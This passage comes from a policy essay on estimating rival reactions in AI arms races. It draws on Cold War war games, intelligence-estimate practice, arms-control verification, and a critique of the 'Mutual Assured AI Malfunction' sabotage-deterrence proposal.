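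Higher stakes don't settle the matter. A planner who fears human extinction might set *L* at 10,000, which would lower the threshold to about 0.3 percent even with a 30 percent chance of a reaction. But if an AI race could itself end in catastrophe, *D* should rise too, and setting it at 5,000 brings the threshold back to 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *q* for any AI programme.

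### Did Proud Prophet make leaders more careful?

Exercises could reduce the danger if they made leaders more cautious. The usual example is Proud Prophet, a secret American war game played in 1983. Schelling proposed it and directed the umpires. Several hundred players tested existing plans for war with the Soviet Union, according to Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would reveal the game to Moscow at a tense time.

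The game began with a Soviet germ attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviet side would accept a ceasefire after such a strike, but the Soviet team responded with nuclear weapons of its own. Both teams moved to larger weapons, although they had a hotline and used it to explain themselves. Weinberger, following NATO doctrine, eventually ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the death toll in the game reached half a billion.

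Paul Bracken, a political scientist and the game's chronicler, writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. He argues that the game moderated the Reagan administration's rhetoric and thinking about nuclear war.

The available documents can't confirm this. The Pentagon has released the official report on the game but blacked out the findings. Jones relies mainly on Bracken's book, a magazine article, and an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game. Bracken and Karber know more about the game than almost anyone, but both were involved and have reason to think it mattered. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* notes that nobody knows whether Weinberger ever briefed the president on the game.

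Reagan already held some of these views. Fourteen months before the game, he said in a speech that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982). According to the National Security Archive, he had worried about nuclear weapons for years, and a February 1982 briefing on American war plans may have strengthened his dislike of the weapons, though there is no record of what he thought of the briefing.

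Even if Bracken is right, the game changed ideas about *using* nuclear weapons, not about building them. The United States began deploying new Pershing II missiles in West Germany that November, as planned. *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983) had proposed a missile defence programme in March, before the game, and that programme also went ahead. Leaders can come out of a war game more afraid of war but just as willing to buy weapons, and in peacetime a rival sees only the buying.

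Proud Prophet was one game, so it also cannot establish that nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control", as the *New York Times* summary of Langewiesche's *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (2024) says. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) finds that senior officials in the declassified games it studied decided against nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they worried about their reputations. A more recent game about a war between the United States and China ended in general nuclear war in 3 of 15 runs, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games*.

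Leaders may ignore an exercise, even an accurate one. In the Sigma games of the 1960s, players including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, explored deeper American involvement in the Vietnam War. The games projected that bombing would fail and that the war would be long and costly, but according to the Hoover Institution, there is little evidence that they influenced policy.

An exercise can also frighten the other side. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, while Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. A presidential advisory board later concluded, in a review since published by the National Security Archive, that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The CIA had played down the danger in 1984, and historians still disagree about how serious it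 was. The evidence that Able Archer alarmed Moscow is still at least as good as the evidence that Proud Prophet calmed Washington.

### Making estimates harder to misuse

If each scenario came with a probability, a minister could compare that probability with the threshold. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend using scenarios to widen the range of futures that officials consider, and forecasts to estimate how likely each one is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, provide good evidence that exact numbers are worth having. They rounded 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, to match the vaguer scales that agencies use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this did not depend on the forecasters being unusually educated or good with numbers.

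One official American probability scale has seven equal steps, so the lowest covers everything from 0 to about 14 percent. A reader given that lowest rating cannot tell a 1 percent threat from a 10 percent one. In Northland's case, if Southland did not react, the counter-capability would be a waste of money at 1 percent but well worth its cost at 10 percent.

The forecasts in that study concerned questions that judges could later settle, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date, not what AI will do by 2035. Disasters are also too rare for anyone to tell whether their true odds were 1 percent or 5 percent. An agency could instead ask about nearer signs, such as whether criminals will use an AI tool to shut down a hospital in the next year, and then check how accurate its forecasts were.

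Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman suggest choosing a base case and also testing each policy against more dangerous futures, according to a summary by UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university site. This is easier than estimating the probability of every future. But a policy that works best in the most dangerous future may do badly in the most likely one, and a minister would then need to estimate how likely each future is.

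Recording dissent is an easier remedy. The 9/11 Commission thought National Intelligence Estimates could bring disputes into the open, and found that the agencies had produced none on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks. As a result, officials never had to settle whether al-Qaeda was a nuisance or a new kind of danger. A 2017 assessment, by contrast, showed how confident each agency was that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence", while the NSA had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that analysts often confuse confidence with probability, so even this disagreement was hard to interpret.

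A minister cannot tell from a dissent alone which agency is right. During the missile gap, a politician who wanted more missiles could quote the Air Force, whose estimates were the worst. Printing each agency's past accuracy beside its dissent would make such selective quoting harder.

The most direct remedy for the risk of a race is to require an estimate of how the rival will react. American analysts in the Cold War almost never made one, and Congress did not ask for one when it set the duties of the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI. A government could refuse to consider any counter-capability until someone had written down what the rival would think it was for, what the rival would build in response, and what the rival would build anyway. Officials who want the programme should not write this estimate, because they have every reason to assume that the rival will not react.

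Such estimates will often be wrong. In 1966 American analysts expected Soviet restraint that never came. In Proud Prophet the American side misjudged a Soviet team made up of Americans, who used Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. Real Soviet commanders might have been harder to predict. According to the official report on the game, signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand "even in a game". Still, a planner who leaves out the reaction has in effect estimated it at zero, and a rough guess should usually be better.

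### Defences, intelligence and agreements

Defences that cannot attack anyone keep *q* low, which makes them the safest response to a severe forecast. An agency that finds flaws in hospital software and reports all of them to the makers comes close to a pure defence. The main limit of such defences is that they may not prevent enough of the loss. For example, repairs can't protect a hospital from a flaw that nobody has found.

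Defences can also threaten other countries. A country with a good enough missile shield could strike first and then block the few missiles its enemy had left. In the speech that presented missile defence as a way to stop relying on the threat of retaliation, Reagan acknowledged that others might see defences combined with offensive weapons as aggressive. An AI system that protected one country's networks almost perfectly would raise a similar worry, because that country could attack other networks without fearing a reply.

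Satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites ended fears of a missile gap, but more information is not always enough. Before September 11, nobody had the job of combining what the agencies knew about Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The NSA had records from which it could have identified him, but it waited for another agency to ask. In March 2000 the CIA received a report that he had flown to Los Angeles, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone passed it to the FBI.

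Evidence about a rival's capabilities is also harder to collect with AI. A photograph can show a data centre but not what the models inside it can do. The surest way to find out is to break into the rival's computers, which raises Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma again.

Verified agreements can reduce both the threat and the rival's fear. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off.

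AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning to examine the inner workings of a model, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The private companies that build the leading models would have to let inspectors see their secrets, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Governments could at least count chips, which are physical objects, but a count does not show what the chips are running, and better methods get more out of the same number of chips. Even when inspectors can count the weapons, a treaty is no longer guaranteed. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

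Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, through which governments share information about military AI without agreeing to limits. These are easier to negotiate because no government has to give anything up, but that also means a government can describe its harmless projects and keep quiet about the rest.

### Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries should deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert hacking and, if that failed, extend to physical attacks on data centres. A country that expected sabotage would have little reason to try. Schmidt had chaired the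 2021 commission that told the United States to win the AI competition, and Wang had warned Congress about Chinese spending, so neither man was inclined to play down the Chinese threat.

The threat has to be credible, which takes preparation. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues for expanding American cyberattack capabilities and watching rival AI programmes more closely. It also calls for stricter controls on AI chips, treating them "more like uranium", and for stronger supply chains for military technology and computing power.

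Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects might make a race less likely, because a project that rivals would probably wreck is a worse investment. Governments can already hack each other's data centres, and agreed rules might be safer than an attack improvised in a panic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, still allow a possible role for "carefully crafted deterrence measures". There is also some evidence that threats to computer systems would not lead straight to nuclear war. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a war game with 580 players and found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. However, the game did not test threats against AI projects.

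The objection is that the threat creates the fear it is meant to manage. To be ready to carry it out, the United States would need to put hacking tools inside Chinese data centres. Chinese engineers who found them might suspect preparations for a war over Taiwan. China would then have good reason to hide its AI projects, protect them better and plant similar tools in American data centres. Hiding the projects would make American analysts more suspicious.

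The nuclear comparison also fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, so a country that launches nothing can expect to be left alone. Sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeds, based on a judgement about what it is trying to do. A country building a large data centre for its own businesses could not be sure of escaping sabotage. The US government now calls ordinary AI "super intelligence", which would make mistaken attacks more likely. An exaggerated threat assessment, which in the five steps leads a government to buy something, could here lead directly to an attack.

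Writing about Pearl Harbor, Schelling also warned that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The United States had kept its fleet in Hawaii partly to deter Japan, and Japan attacked the fleet. Sabotage tools are even more exposed than ships, because a rival can delete them as soon as it finds them. In a crisis, their owner would be under pressure to use them before the rival deleted them.

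The scheme calls for more offensive tools and limits none, so Fujimoto and Benz are generous in presenting it as an example of arms control. It would be safer if rivals first agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance and could check each other's data centres for signs of one. But governments that could do both would already have most of what they need for a treaty.
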